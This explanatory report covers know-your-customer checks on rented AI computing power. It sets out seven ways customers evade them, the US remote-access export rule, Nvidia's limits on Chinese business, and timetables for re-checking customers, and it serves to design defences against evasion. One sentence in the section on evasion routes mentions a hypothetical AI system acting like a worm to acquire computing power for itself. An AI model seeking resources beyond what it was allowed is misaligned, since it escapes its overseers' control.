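# Measures to make customer checks on rented AI computing power harder to evade

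## What customer checks on rented computing power are, and how they are evaded

Customer checks on rented computing power are the steps a company that rents out AI chips takes to find out who is using them. Banks call the same practice "know your customer", or KYC. Compute KYC is a compute provider's duty to identify a customer, verify the customer's identity and judge the risk, both before and during the rental. A compute provider is any company that rents out computing power on AI chips, whether or not it owns the chips. An evader is a customer who hides identity, ownership, purpose or scale of use to pass the checks.

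Governments have two reasons to want such checks, and export control is the more pressing one. US rules restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to companies based in China. When a company rents chips instead, they stay in a data centre in a third country and the company uses them remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, used to advise that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Meanwhile, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips appeared free to rent time on them in those countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now maintains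 that a rule of October 2023 already forbade this. It has since stated the restriction explicitly in its remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The other reason is safety. Models trained with the most computation tend to be the most capable, so a government that wants to know who is building them can ask the few companies that supply the computation. Egan and Heim (2023) make this argument in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, the first detailed proposal for compute KYC. They add that controlling rental has a practical advantage, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

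### What a provider sees

Most rental is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider keeps the chips running in its data centre, and the customer connects over the internet, loads its own software and pays by the chip-hour, which is one AI chip rented for one hour. Some customers get a virtual computer that shares a physical machine with others, while some get the whole machine to themselves, known in the trade as "bare metal". The legal definition of IaaS in Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* covers both.

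A customer who wants a handful of chips can often open an account online, but an order for thousands is handled differently. Egan and Heim point out that AI chips are scarce enough for large customers to book ahead, that developers want them in one cluster with fast connections, and that customers spending tens of millions of dollars usually negotiate with a sales team. During those negotiations, a provider may already make some inquiries, if only to make sure it will be paid.

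In the ordinary course of business, the provider learns the account holder's name and payment details, the network addresses the customer connects from, and how much data flows in and out. It also knows the type and number of chips, the layout of the cluster and the chip-hours used.

A cloud provider normally does not know what its chips are computing. Cloud contracts promise confidentiality, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. Training a model and running a finished one for its users (inference) both use many chips, so a provider cannot always tell them apart from the bill alone. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that providers could learn to recognise a large training run, and measure its size, from technical data that they mostly hold already. They think providers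 would need access to the customer's code and data to answer finer questions, such as which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. They also consider it an open problem how to keep recognising training runs when customers disguise them.

The customer's stated purpose is therefore hard to check, so compute KYC has to rely mainly on who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. Most evasion involves falsifying one or the other.

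### Identify, verify, judge the risk

Customer checks on rented computing power are modelled on the checks banks carry out. To identify a person, a bank collects their name, date of birth, address and an official identifying number. For a corporate customer, the rules of FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, also require the bank to identify everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. The bank then verifies this information, for instance against identity documents or government registers. To judge the risk, it builds a profile of each customer, examines riskier customers more closely, monitors accounts for activity that does not match the profile, and reports suspicious activity to the government.

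FinCEN distinguishes verifying a person's identity from establishing that the person owns or controls the company, as National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains. A bank may rely on what the customer tells it about ownership unless it knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on that information. A customer can therefore pass the check with a genuine passport and a false statement of ownership.

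### The scheme of 2023

Egan and Heim credit Microsoft and other AI researchers with proposing the concept. Their own contribution was to set out in some detail who would have to check whom, and when.

They propose full checks only for customers whose computing adds up to a set number of operations (single arithmetic steps). This threshold would initially be about the number used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which they estimate cost $50 million to train. Other customers might face a light check or none. A much lower threshold, they argue, would burden the industry and produce more information than anyone could use. They acknowledge that some dangerous work would fall below the threshold, since certain models that raise chemical and biological weapons concerns need little computing power. Their proposal covers only training, not inference. Government and industry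 would revise the threshold regularly, lowering it as developers learn to get more from each operation and perhaps raising it as society gets better at handling the risks.

Above the threshold, a provider would have duties similar to a bank's. It would collect the customer's incorporation papers, registered address, tax number and directors' names, along with the birth dates, nationalities and identity numbers of key personnel and owners, and check what it could against official registers. It would ask what the computing was for and, if the customer planned to sublet it, to whom. It would keep records of access granted and refused, watch for usage that did not match the stated purpose, and report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile. Signs of high risk include being on the US Entity List (BIS's list of restricted parties), strong ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, and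 a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need.

Under the scheme, providers would also share information to catch customers who split their orders among several providers, subject to antitrust law and using techniques that protect privacy. A new unit in the Commerce Department would design the rules with industry, and could investigate individual companies and impose penalties. Egan and Heim also want other governments to adopt matching rules, since otherwise customers who value privacy would move to countries with weaker ones.

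In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring US cloud-infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have to tell the government when foreigners train large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* (2024). There was no sign of a final rule by late 2026. The proposal does not appear among the spring 2025 agenda items in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). It is also absent from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a selective list of the July 2026 agenda that has a heading for withdrawn rules. The proposal was based on two presidential orders.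 A later order revoked the one on AI in January 2025, but a presidential document on govinfo, the government's publications site, still lists the 2021 order on malicious cyber activity among the measures in force.

### From chip-hours to operations

A threshold in operations is useful only if a provider can work it out from its own books. It nearly can. The provider knows the type of chip, and hence its top speed, and it knows the hours. What it has to assume is the utilisation, the share of that top speed that goes into useful calculation. For a chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation:

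10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour

Take 10²⁶ operations as a round figure for a very large training run:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 7,900 chips running day and night for a year. If the chips were twice as fast, half as many would be enough.

The estimate depends on the assumed utilisation. At 20% utilisation the same run takes about 139 million chip-hours, and at 60% about 46 million. A cautious provider could assume 100% utilisation, in which case a customer might reach 10²⁶ operations after 28 million chip-hours. A customer's total usage can also overstate the computing used to train the final model. Egan and Heim note that developers experiment before and around the final run, so a project's total computing may be two to four times what the finished model took. A customer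 billed for 10²⁶ operations may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of that.

To avoid discovering a large customer too late, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. With the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and the 40% assumption, the warnings would come at about 35 million and 56 million chip-hours. A customer who reached the threshold without having gone through the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either very little computing power or enormously more. That seems right for customers with nothing to hide, but an evader has good reason to keep each account between those extremes. Four accounts with 17 million chip-hours each add up to about 10²⁶ operations, and none of them triggers even the first warning.

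### Seven ways round the checks

The crudest way to evade the checks is to use a false identity, with either forged papers or the details of a real person who knows nothing about it. This works better for small online accounts than for large orders, where the applicant has to deal with a sales team. Egan and Heim also raise the possibility of an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire computing power for itself. They want providers to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity.

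A front company can evade customer checks without forging documents. It is a properly registered business with real directors, and it rents chips for someone who could not rent them directly. The person or company in control is further up the chain of ownership, which ends with the ultimate parent, so the provider can confirm every name it receives and still not learn who gives the orders. In banking, shell companies have made enforcement difficult for FinCEN for years. Compute rental has one advantage over banking, which is that very few customers want thousands of advanced chips, so a government team could feasibly investigate them one at a time, as Egan and Heim propose.

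A reseller buys computing power from a provider and sells it to its own customers, whom the provider never meets. The provider may therefore check the reseller thoroughly and correctly but learn nothing useful about those customers. Foreign resellers of US cloud services generally do not track who their customers are, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024). Reselling is a normal business, so a provider cannot treat every reseller as a suspect.

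An evader can stay below the threshold by splitting a large amount of computing over linked accounts (accounts that look separate but are controlled by the same person or group), several providers, or smaller projects. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began to break their transactions up across accounts and days, a practice called structuring, which US law now treats as a crime in itself. AI training is harder to split than cash because developers want their chips in one well-connected cluster. How long that obstacle will last is uncertain, and Egan and Heim advise the government to watch whether developers change their methods in response to the checks. A provider can look for linked accounts among its own customers, but orders spread over several providers can be detected only if the providers share information.

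Even an accurate check at sign-up can go out of date, because a new owner may buy the company or someone else may take over the account. Banks face the same problem and do not re-verify ownership continuously. FinCEN guidance of February 2026 allows them to verify it only when a customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on the old information, and when their own risk procedures require it. A sale that nobody mentions may trigger none of these checks. Egan and Heim's scheme mainly monitors contracts and usage, and they do not treat a change of control after sign-up as a way to evade the checks.

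Payment can reveal who an evader is, because a bank has usually checked the identity of the person who holds the account or card. Evaders can avoid this by using some cryptocurrencies, prepaid cards or a third party who pays the bill. This hides little by itself if the provider has done the other checks well, but it can protect a false identity or a front company from further scrutiny. Egan and Heim would treat money of unclear origin as a sign of high risk and let the provider demand an explanation, cutting off access if the customer doesn't give one.

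A provider may ignore evasion or actively help with it, because it earns money on every chip-hour. The routes described so far assume a provider that wants to know who its customers are. Regulators are badly placed to notice when a provider does not, since they understand the business less well than the companies they supervise. The closest case in banking involved neglect more than conspiracy. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports from banks rose sharply and customers became more evasive. Enforcement against providers is therefore likely to push evaders towards the other six routes.

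Evaders can combine routes, for example by using a front company to buy through a reseller. Several of the proposed measures work against more than one route.

| Evasion route | Why an ordinary check misses it | Measures meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | The papers look valid | Risk databases that providers share; test purchases that expose weak checks |
| Front company | The company is real, but its controller stays hidden | Duty to trace ownership to the ultimate parent; government authorization tokens (signed, time-limited permissions) for very large allocations |
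| Reseller | The provider checks the reseller and never meets the user | Making suppliers and resellers answerable for the customer's customer |
| Splitting | Each account stays below the threshold | Linking accounts and adding up their usage; risk databases that providers share |
| Change of control after sign-up | The check was correct on the day | Re-checks during the rental; hardware attestation (signed statements from the chips) that ties a verified customer to specific chips |
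| Untraceable payment | No bank has vouched for the payer | Limits on anonymous and cryptocurrency payment |
| Complicit provider | The checker does not want to know | Audits and test purchases by regulators; checks on where the chips are; government authorization tokens |

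## Making suppliers and resellers answerable for the customer's customer

A data centre that rents 400 chips to a reseller has incorporation papers and billing records for the reseller, but not for the people who use the chips. Those people appear only in the reseller's records, have no contract with the data centre, and send their traffic through the reseller's account. The reseller has an honest reason to keep its customer list private, since the data centre could use it to offer those customers a lower price. The reseller's customer may also be another reseller, which makes the chain longer.

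Ordinary KYC requires a company to check whoever signs a contract with it. In a chain of rentals, only the last reseller signs a contract with the user, and that reseller may be a small foreign company that no law requires to check anyone. The companies further up the chain control the supply of chips, which gives them some power over everyone below them. Regulators have therefore tried to make suppliers answerable for customers they have no contract with.

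### Why a seller may prefer not to know

Whether this works depends on what makes the seller liable. If the law punishes a seller only for what it actually knew, ignorance is the cheapest defence. Suppose the seller makes a profit *m* on a sale, a check on the eventual user costs *c*, and there is a probability *p* that the law forbids supplying that user. Assume that a check always finds a forbidden user and that the seller then drops the sale:

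profit without a check = *m*

expected profit with a check = (1 − *p*)*m* − *c*

The seller gains *pm* + *c* by not checking the customer, and this gain is larger when the customer is more suspicious.

Under strict liability, the seller answers for a forbidden user whether or not it knew. Let *q* be the probability that the authorities find out and *F* the penalty. The seller's expected profit without a check falls to *m* − *pqF*, so checking pays when:

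*qF* > *m* + *c*/*p*

Suppose a sale would earn the seller $1 million, a check costs $50,000 and there is a 1-in-20 chance that the customer is a forbidden user. The expected penalty for selling to a forbidden user then has to exceed $2 million before the check is worthwhile for the seller. If the authorities catch one case in ten, the penalty itself has to exceed $20 million. For a customer who looks safer, with a 1-in-100 chance, it has to exceed $60 million. Strict liability therefore encourages sellers to focus their checks on customers who already seem suspicious. Where a reliable check is expensive or impossible, it also gives sellers a reason to refuse those customers.

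A duty to pass checks down by contract demands much less of the seller. The seller complies by adding a clause that obliges the reseller to check its own customers, and then has no reason to find out whether the reseller does so. Requiring the seller to cut off a reseller that breaks the clause gives the clause some force. But if that requirement applies only once the seller learns of the breach, the seller has an incentive to avoid finding out.

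Presumed knowledge takes away this advantage. If the seller doesn't ask, or asks and gets no answer, the law treats it as if it knew. The seller will then ask every time, but it has much less reason to check the answer, because a plausible answer on file protects it even if false.

The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required US cloud providers both to pass customer checks down to their foreign resellers and to cut off resellers that failed to comply. It defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person who opens an account for US cloud infrastructure in order to supply it to a third party. A provider would have had to make sure that each foreign reseller kept a written programme for identifying customers, and to give the department a copy on request. On evidence that a reseller had no such programme, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious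 use, the provider would have had to act, and to end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix the problem. The weakness is that a written programme is easy to produce, and a provider could have read every reseller's programme without seeing any user's name.

BIS took a related approach in a January 2026 rule on licences to sell certain chips to China. The exporter must certify that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures" (Federal Register, 2026). According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the conditions include the recipient's KYC procedures for preventing unauthorised remote use of the chips. An exporter that must sign a statement about another company's customers has a stronger reason to ask questions than a contract clause would give it.

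### How the remote-access rule works

The remote-access rule relies on presumed knowledge. BIS announced it on 15 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing chip restrictions.

US export rules regulate goods, software and technology, but renting a chip over the internet does not move it, so the rule controls rental by restricting where the chips themselves can be sent. Under its new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, re-export it, or transfer it within a foreign country if the company has "knowledge" that the chip is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. A company is restricted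 if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions applies, according to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026).

#### The threshold

TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of one chip's computing power. It is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. For Nvidia's H100, working on 16-bit numbers:

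2 × 494.75 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore crosses the threshold. National Law Review puts the newer B200 at about 36,000 TPP and the B300 at about 54,000, so 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough. The threshold is less than half of what each customer could buy in a year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's licensing scheme, which BIS has formally rescinded.

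At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running all year perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of a very large training run. But the threshold measures how much computing power customers can access at one time, not how long they use it. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s for three years and stay below the limit, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a week.

BIS counts the access that all restricted companies together receive at a data centre, so splitting an order among several Chinese customers there does not reduce the total. It also counts across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one pool of chips over two buildings, though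 two sites that run separately seem to get a threshold each. A company that rents 200 B300s from each of ten unrelated operators stays below the threshold at every one, and its total would be noticed only if somebody added the orders together.

#### Who counts as a restricted company

A chip seller has to identify the owners behind the names on the contracts. BIS wants the seller to establish whether any customer of the data centre is under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a listed country. The stated aim is to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Holland & Knight read this as extending the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. Control is harder to establish because it may not appear in a share register.

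Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it can be to tell who controls a customer. It came under US scrutiny over suspicions that it helped Chinese customers get restricted Nvidia chips, and it has denied illegally diverting chips to China. Reuters found filings showing that a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had financed a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. A seller who found such filings would have to decide whether the financing amounted to control, which could depend on loan terms the seller has no right to see.

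The word "for" extends the rule further, to access through an intermediary such as a reseller, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also intends the rule to cover a customer with no Chinese owner that trains AI models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. Read literally, that could include a European developer with a single Chinese corporate client. Data centres are least able to check compliance with this part of the rule, because they normally cannot see what their customers compute or for whom.

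#### Knowledge and silence

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and this awareness is inferred from wilful avoidance of the facts. But BIS's general guidance lets an exporter rely on what a customer says when nothing looks suspicious.

A note to section 744.24 sets a higher standard for anyone supplying a data centre abroad. To show that it lacked knowledge, the exporter should obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, that is a red flag, a sign of possible evasion that the exporter must resolve before going ahead with the sale. If the exporter proceeds without resolving it, BIS presumes that the exporter had knowledge.

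The presumption applies equally to a data centre that refuses to answer and one that cannot answer because its reseller will not tell it. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has to get answers from its resellers or stop dealing with them.

A seller that has a complete and plausible statement on file, and no reason to doubt it, has probably done enough even if the statement is false. US banks' checks on ownership have the same weakness.

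#### After the sale

A data centre could pass every check, install its chips, and then take on Chinese customers. The rule treats this change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country, which needs its own licence. According to WilmerHale, this requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, even if they had no part in importing it. The seller must warn the buyer about this at the time of sale. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster note that this rule has no such exemption.

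Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to restricted companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The legal basis for this requirement is weaker. If the chips stay where they are and their use stays the same, nobody exports or transfers anything, and WilmerHale point out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. The threat is mainly about future supply, so it should worry an operator that plans to buy the next generation of chips much more than one that has finished buying.

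#### The exclusion for recommender systems

The rule waives the licence if restricted companies use the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", though the exporter must still file a report with BIS. A recommender system ranks or suggests products, services or content, as online shops and social networks do. Customers must have designed the system exclusively for that purpose and use it for nothing else. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

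The exclusion spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it depends on the customer's stated purpose. Once the paperwork is complete, the customer can use the same chips to train a language model, and the data centre may not be able to tell.

### One sale, four companies

Suppose a US server maker sells 1,000 B300 chips to a data centre in Spain. The data centre will rent 40 of them to the Spanish subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker and 400 to an Irish reseller. The reseller will rent 200 to a Dublin software company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, and the other 200 to European firms with no Chinese connection.

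software company: 200 × 54,000 = 10,800,000 TPP

carmaker's subsidiary: 40 × 54,000 = 2,160,000 TPP

total: 12,960,000 TPP

Neither customer reaches the threshold alone, but together they exceed it.

| Company | What it knows already | What it needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker | Its buyer and the number of chips | How the data centre checks its customers, who owns those customers and the reseller's, and the total computing power going to restricted companies |
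| Data centre | The carmaker's subsidiary and the reseller | Who rents from the reseller, who owns them, and how many chips they have |
| Reseller | The names of its own customers | The software company's ultimate parent, and whether any other customer works for a restricted company |
| Software company | That its parent is in Shenzhen | Nothing |

If the reseller answers truthfully, the data centre can calculate the total and pass it to the server maker. They can then apply for a licence, or the data centre can cut the two Chinese-owned customers' combined allocation by 18 chips to 222, which comes to 11,988,000 TPP.

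If the reseller refuses, the data centre cannot say who uses 400 chips, which is a red flag for the server maker. The server maker can then ship without a licence only if it resolves the red flag, for example by getting the data centre to drop the reseller.

If the reseller lies, the sale probably goes ahead, because the server maker and the data centre both have their paperwork. The reseller already knows what the other parties would have to find out, and it has the strongest motive to hide it. It is unclear whether a reseller that never holds a chip is "responsible" for the hardware under the rule. US export law separately forbids causing or aiding a violation, but a small company with no assets in the United States has less to fear from a US penalty than a server maker does.

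The example is set in Spain because in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, BIS now requires a licence for the chips themselves, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. This rule comes closest to strict liability, since whether the seller needs a licence doesn't depend on what it knows about the users. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

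That exemption does not release US companies from section 744.24. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia stringe il noleggio cloud alla Cina* reports that Tencent, another Chinese technology group, has an agreement with the US company Oracle to rent 100,000 chips in South-East Asia. WilmerHale find no exception in the rule for data centres that US companies operate abroad.

### Gaps and disputes over authority

The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States. A chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported, and BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not apply to computing power rented from a US facility. The Dublin software company could therefore rent its 200 chips in Virginia without triggering section 744.24. The 2024 proposal would have covered US providers, but it would mostly have required them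 to identify foreign customers and included no general ban on serving Chinese ones.

BIS's authority is also in doubt because it earlier advised that the export rules don't cover renting out computing capacity. It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Commerce Department power to regulate remote access to restricted technology. WilmerHale infer that BIS thought it needed a new statute, which makes it awkward for the agency to claim much of the same power without one. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

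More boldly, BIS claims that its October 2023 rule already forbade such rentals. It reads the words "for an entity" as covering any Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the agency's position on earlier deployments contestable. A company that relied on the earlier advice has a fair complaint, and must now either report itself for something it believed was lawful or hope that BIS does not investigate.

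The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate had still not approved it on 27 November, according to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. If the Senate does not vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses and must be reintroduced. The Act would give BIS a stronger legal basis for regulating existing rentals, where no chip changes hands, but it would not settle how far down the chain of customers a company must check. JPMorgan analysts expect that enforcing the Act could require Asian cloud providers to verify their customers and obtain licences, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

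### Nvidia's limit on Chinese business

Nvidia makes most of these chips and demand exceeds supply, so it can impose its own conditions. On 3 November 2026, before BIS announced the rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia's sales and regional teams passed on the requirement orally. According to TecnoAndroid, the requirement applied worldwide but only to new contracts, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

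CNBC later reported that Nvidia would not sell to customers who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* reports that Nvidia had also sent buyers notices that the Remote Access Security Act could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action. These reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and Nvidia has not published any terms.

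A limit of this kind is simple to state, but it allows far more than the rule does. A data centre with 2,000 B300s could rent 980 to Chinese companies and stay within a 49% limit. Those 980 chips provide about 53 million TPP, more than four times BIS's threshold. The one-half figure matches BIS's reading of the 2023 rule, but BIS asks whether a single restricted company is the main user, while Nvidia counts all Chinese customers together.

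Sellers became much stricter once the rule was in force. CNBC reported on 26 November, citing two people familiar with the matter, that companies selling Nvidia chips had told neoclouds, firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Stan (2026) points out in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that this is stricter than Nvidia's own limit. It is also stricter than the law, which permits up to 222 B300s per data centre. The calculation above suggests that sellers might do this because, when the penalty is large and the answers are hard to verify, turning away a whole class of customers costs less than checking each one. A ban also spares the seller from adding up TPP, but someone still has to find out which customers are Chinese.

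Nvidia seems to be moving towards identifying its customers' customers itself. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. Such a list would show Nvidia who the neoclouds' customers are, which a contract clause does not. If a customer on the list is itself a reseller, its users remain hidden.

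Within two weeks of the announcement, sellers had reportedly changed whom they were willing to supply. This is the best evidence so far that liability higher up the chain changes behaviour in compute rental. It does not show whether Chinese companies have lost access, and the money on offer for evasion is considerable. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, negotiated with European neoclouds for clusters of 8,000 or more chips, and TecnoAndroid reports a proposal that it pay 30% to 50% more than a non-Chinese customer, in advance. In the calculation above, such a premium raises *m*, and so raises the penalty needed to make a seller check its customers.

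### What it costs

The direct burden is a second layer of due diligence. A chip seller that used to check one data centre now has to collect that data centre's checks on all its customers, judge whether those checks are good enough, and keep records it can show to BIS. The data centre has to do the same with its resellers. Because a change of use also needs a licence, the data centre has to keep its checks up to date. Holland & Knight expect a significant new burden across the supply chain, from chip designers to cloud providers.

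Lost sales may cost more than the paperwork. According to Stan, thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Stan also reports that B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month, though much of that month came before the rule, so the rule cannot account for the whole fall. Nvidia's own limit had already alarmed operators. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business." An operator in Singapore told reporters that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

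Nvidia has also temporarily stopped server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, from shipping orders to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited by Leon in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*. Such a pause also delays data centres that have no Chinese customers.

Small resellers face the most uncertainty. BIS expects "sufficient information" about a data centre's checks, which leaves open whether a reseller must name its customers or may just declare that none of them is Chinese-owned. Naming them reveals a commercial secret to the data centre, which could compete for the same business. But the data centre could lose its chip supply, so it may not accept a declaration alone. A large reseller can hire lawyers and buy ownership data, but if a small one can't, the data centre may prefer to rent its chips to someone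 whose customers are easier to explain.

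## Re-checking customers after sign-up

Under the remote-access rule, a data centre can need a new licence when the use of its chips changes. The operator has to notice the change first, and its sign-up check can't show it, because that check described the customer on a single day, often long before the customer rented much computing power.

### What changes after the first day

A thief can hijack an account by stealing a customer's login, or a customer can sell or lend its account by handing over the login. The name in the provider's records stays the same in both cases. A customer whose account was hijacked will probably complain, but one that sold or lent its account has good reason to keep quiet.

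A sale of the whole company is harder to detect. The customer is still the same legal entity, with the same tax number and often the same staff, but it has a new ultimate parent. Such sales are usually lawful, and the customer may not realise that its compute provider needs to know. The provider also has little chance of noticing when a customer starts working for a new client without a change of owner.

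A customer check that was adequate at sign-up can become inadequate as the customer rents more computing power. A few questions are probably enough before a provider rents out eight chips for a trial, but if the same account later rents 2,000, the provider still has only the answers it collected for the trial. *When Anyone Can Be Anyone*, from ACAMS, a professional body for anti-money-laundering staff, describes invented businesses that pass a bank's first checks, build up a plausible transaction history, and only then start committing fraud. A compute customer could do the same, so a year of bills paid on time is weak evidence that the customer is legitimate.

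### Three timetables for re-checks

A provider can re-check every customer at a fixed interval. If the interval is a year and a change is equally likely on any day, the next check comes six months later on average. How much that matters depends on how many chips the customer has:

8 chips × 4,380 hours ≈ 35,000 chip-hours

2,000 chips × 4,380 hours ≈ 8.8 million chip-hours

With a fixed interval, a customer cannot put off the check by keeping quiet. But a single interval for everyone wastes effort on small customers and leaves large ones unchecked for too long.

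Alternatively, the provider can re-check a customer after events such as a change of owner, a new payment method, a new administrator or a login from an unusual place. Heim and colleagues think much of the data that providers already hold could also support identity checks. Banks watch for similar signs. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, lists some of them in its *Horizon Scan* of December 2025, including a network address that does not fit the customer's profile and one device shared by several supposedly separate parties.

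Event-driven checks can be fast, but they depend on the provider finding out about the event. The provider's own systems record a new administrator but not a new owner. To learn of a change in ownership, the provider can require customers to report it, which works for honest customers, or pay for alerts from company registers.

The third design counts chip-hours and re-checks the customer each time its usage since the last check reaches a set amount. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, so counting them costs almost nothing. The design also limits the most important quantity, which is how much computing power a new owner can use before the next check. If the set amount is 1 million chip-hours, the new owner can use no more than that, however quickly it works. A customer with 2,000 chips reaches that amount every 21 days, and one with eight chips takes about 14 years.

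Checking a large customer every three weeks is a lot of work, so a provider might prefer to re-check customers at usage thresholds that get further apart, such as 100,000, 1 million and 10 million chip-hours. This requires fewer checks, but the gaps between them are widest at the highest usage. A customer can use 9 million chip-hours between the last two checks.

### One company, sold in May

Alvor Imaging, an invented Portuguese company, analyses medical scans. It opens an account on 1 January, passes the sign-up check and rents eight H100s. On 1 April it increases this to 200. On 15 May a holding company buys all its shares, giving it a new ultimate parent in Beijing, but nobody tells the provider about the sale.

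A buyer in a hurry might install a new administrator on 1 June and expand to 2,000 chips on 1 July, well above the threshold in the remote-access rule. A patient buyer would keep the old administrator and bank card and stay at 200 chips.

| Timetable | Hasty buyer: first check after the sale | Chip-hours used since the sale | Patient buyer: first check after the sale | Chip-hours used since the sale |
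|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 January, after 231 days | 9.1 million | 1 January, after 231 days | 1.1 million |
| On a new administrator, payment method or unusual login | 1 June, after 17 days | 82,000 | None | No limit |
| At 100,000, 1 million and 10 million chip-hours | 12 July, after 58 days | 772,000 | 22 October, after 160 days | 772,000 |

Event-driven checks are by far the best option against the hasty buyer, but they are useless against the patient one. An alert from the Portuguese company register could help against both, if the sale appears there and the provider subscribes. Checks based on chip-hours do moderately well in both cases, but partly by luck. If the sale had come just after Alvor passed 1 million chip-hours, the next check would have been at 10 million, more than six months away even with 2,000 chips running.

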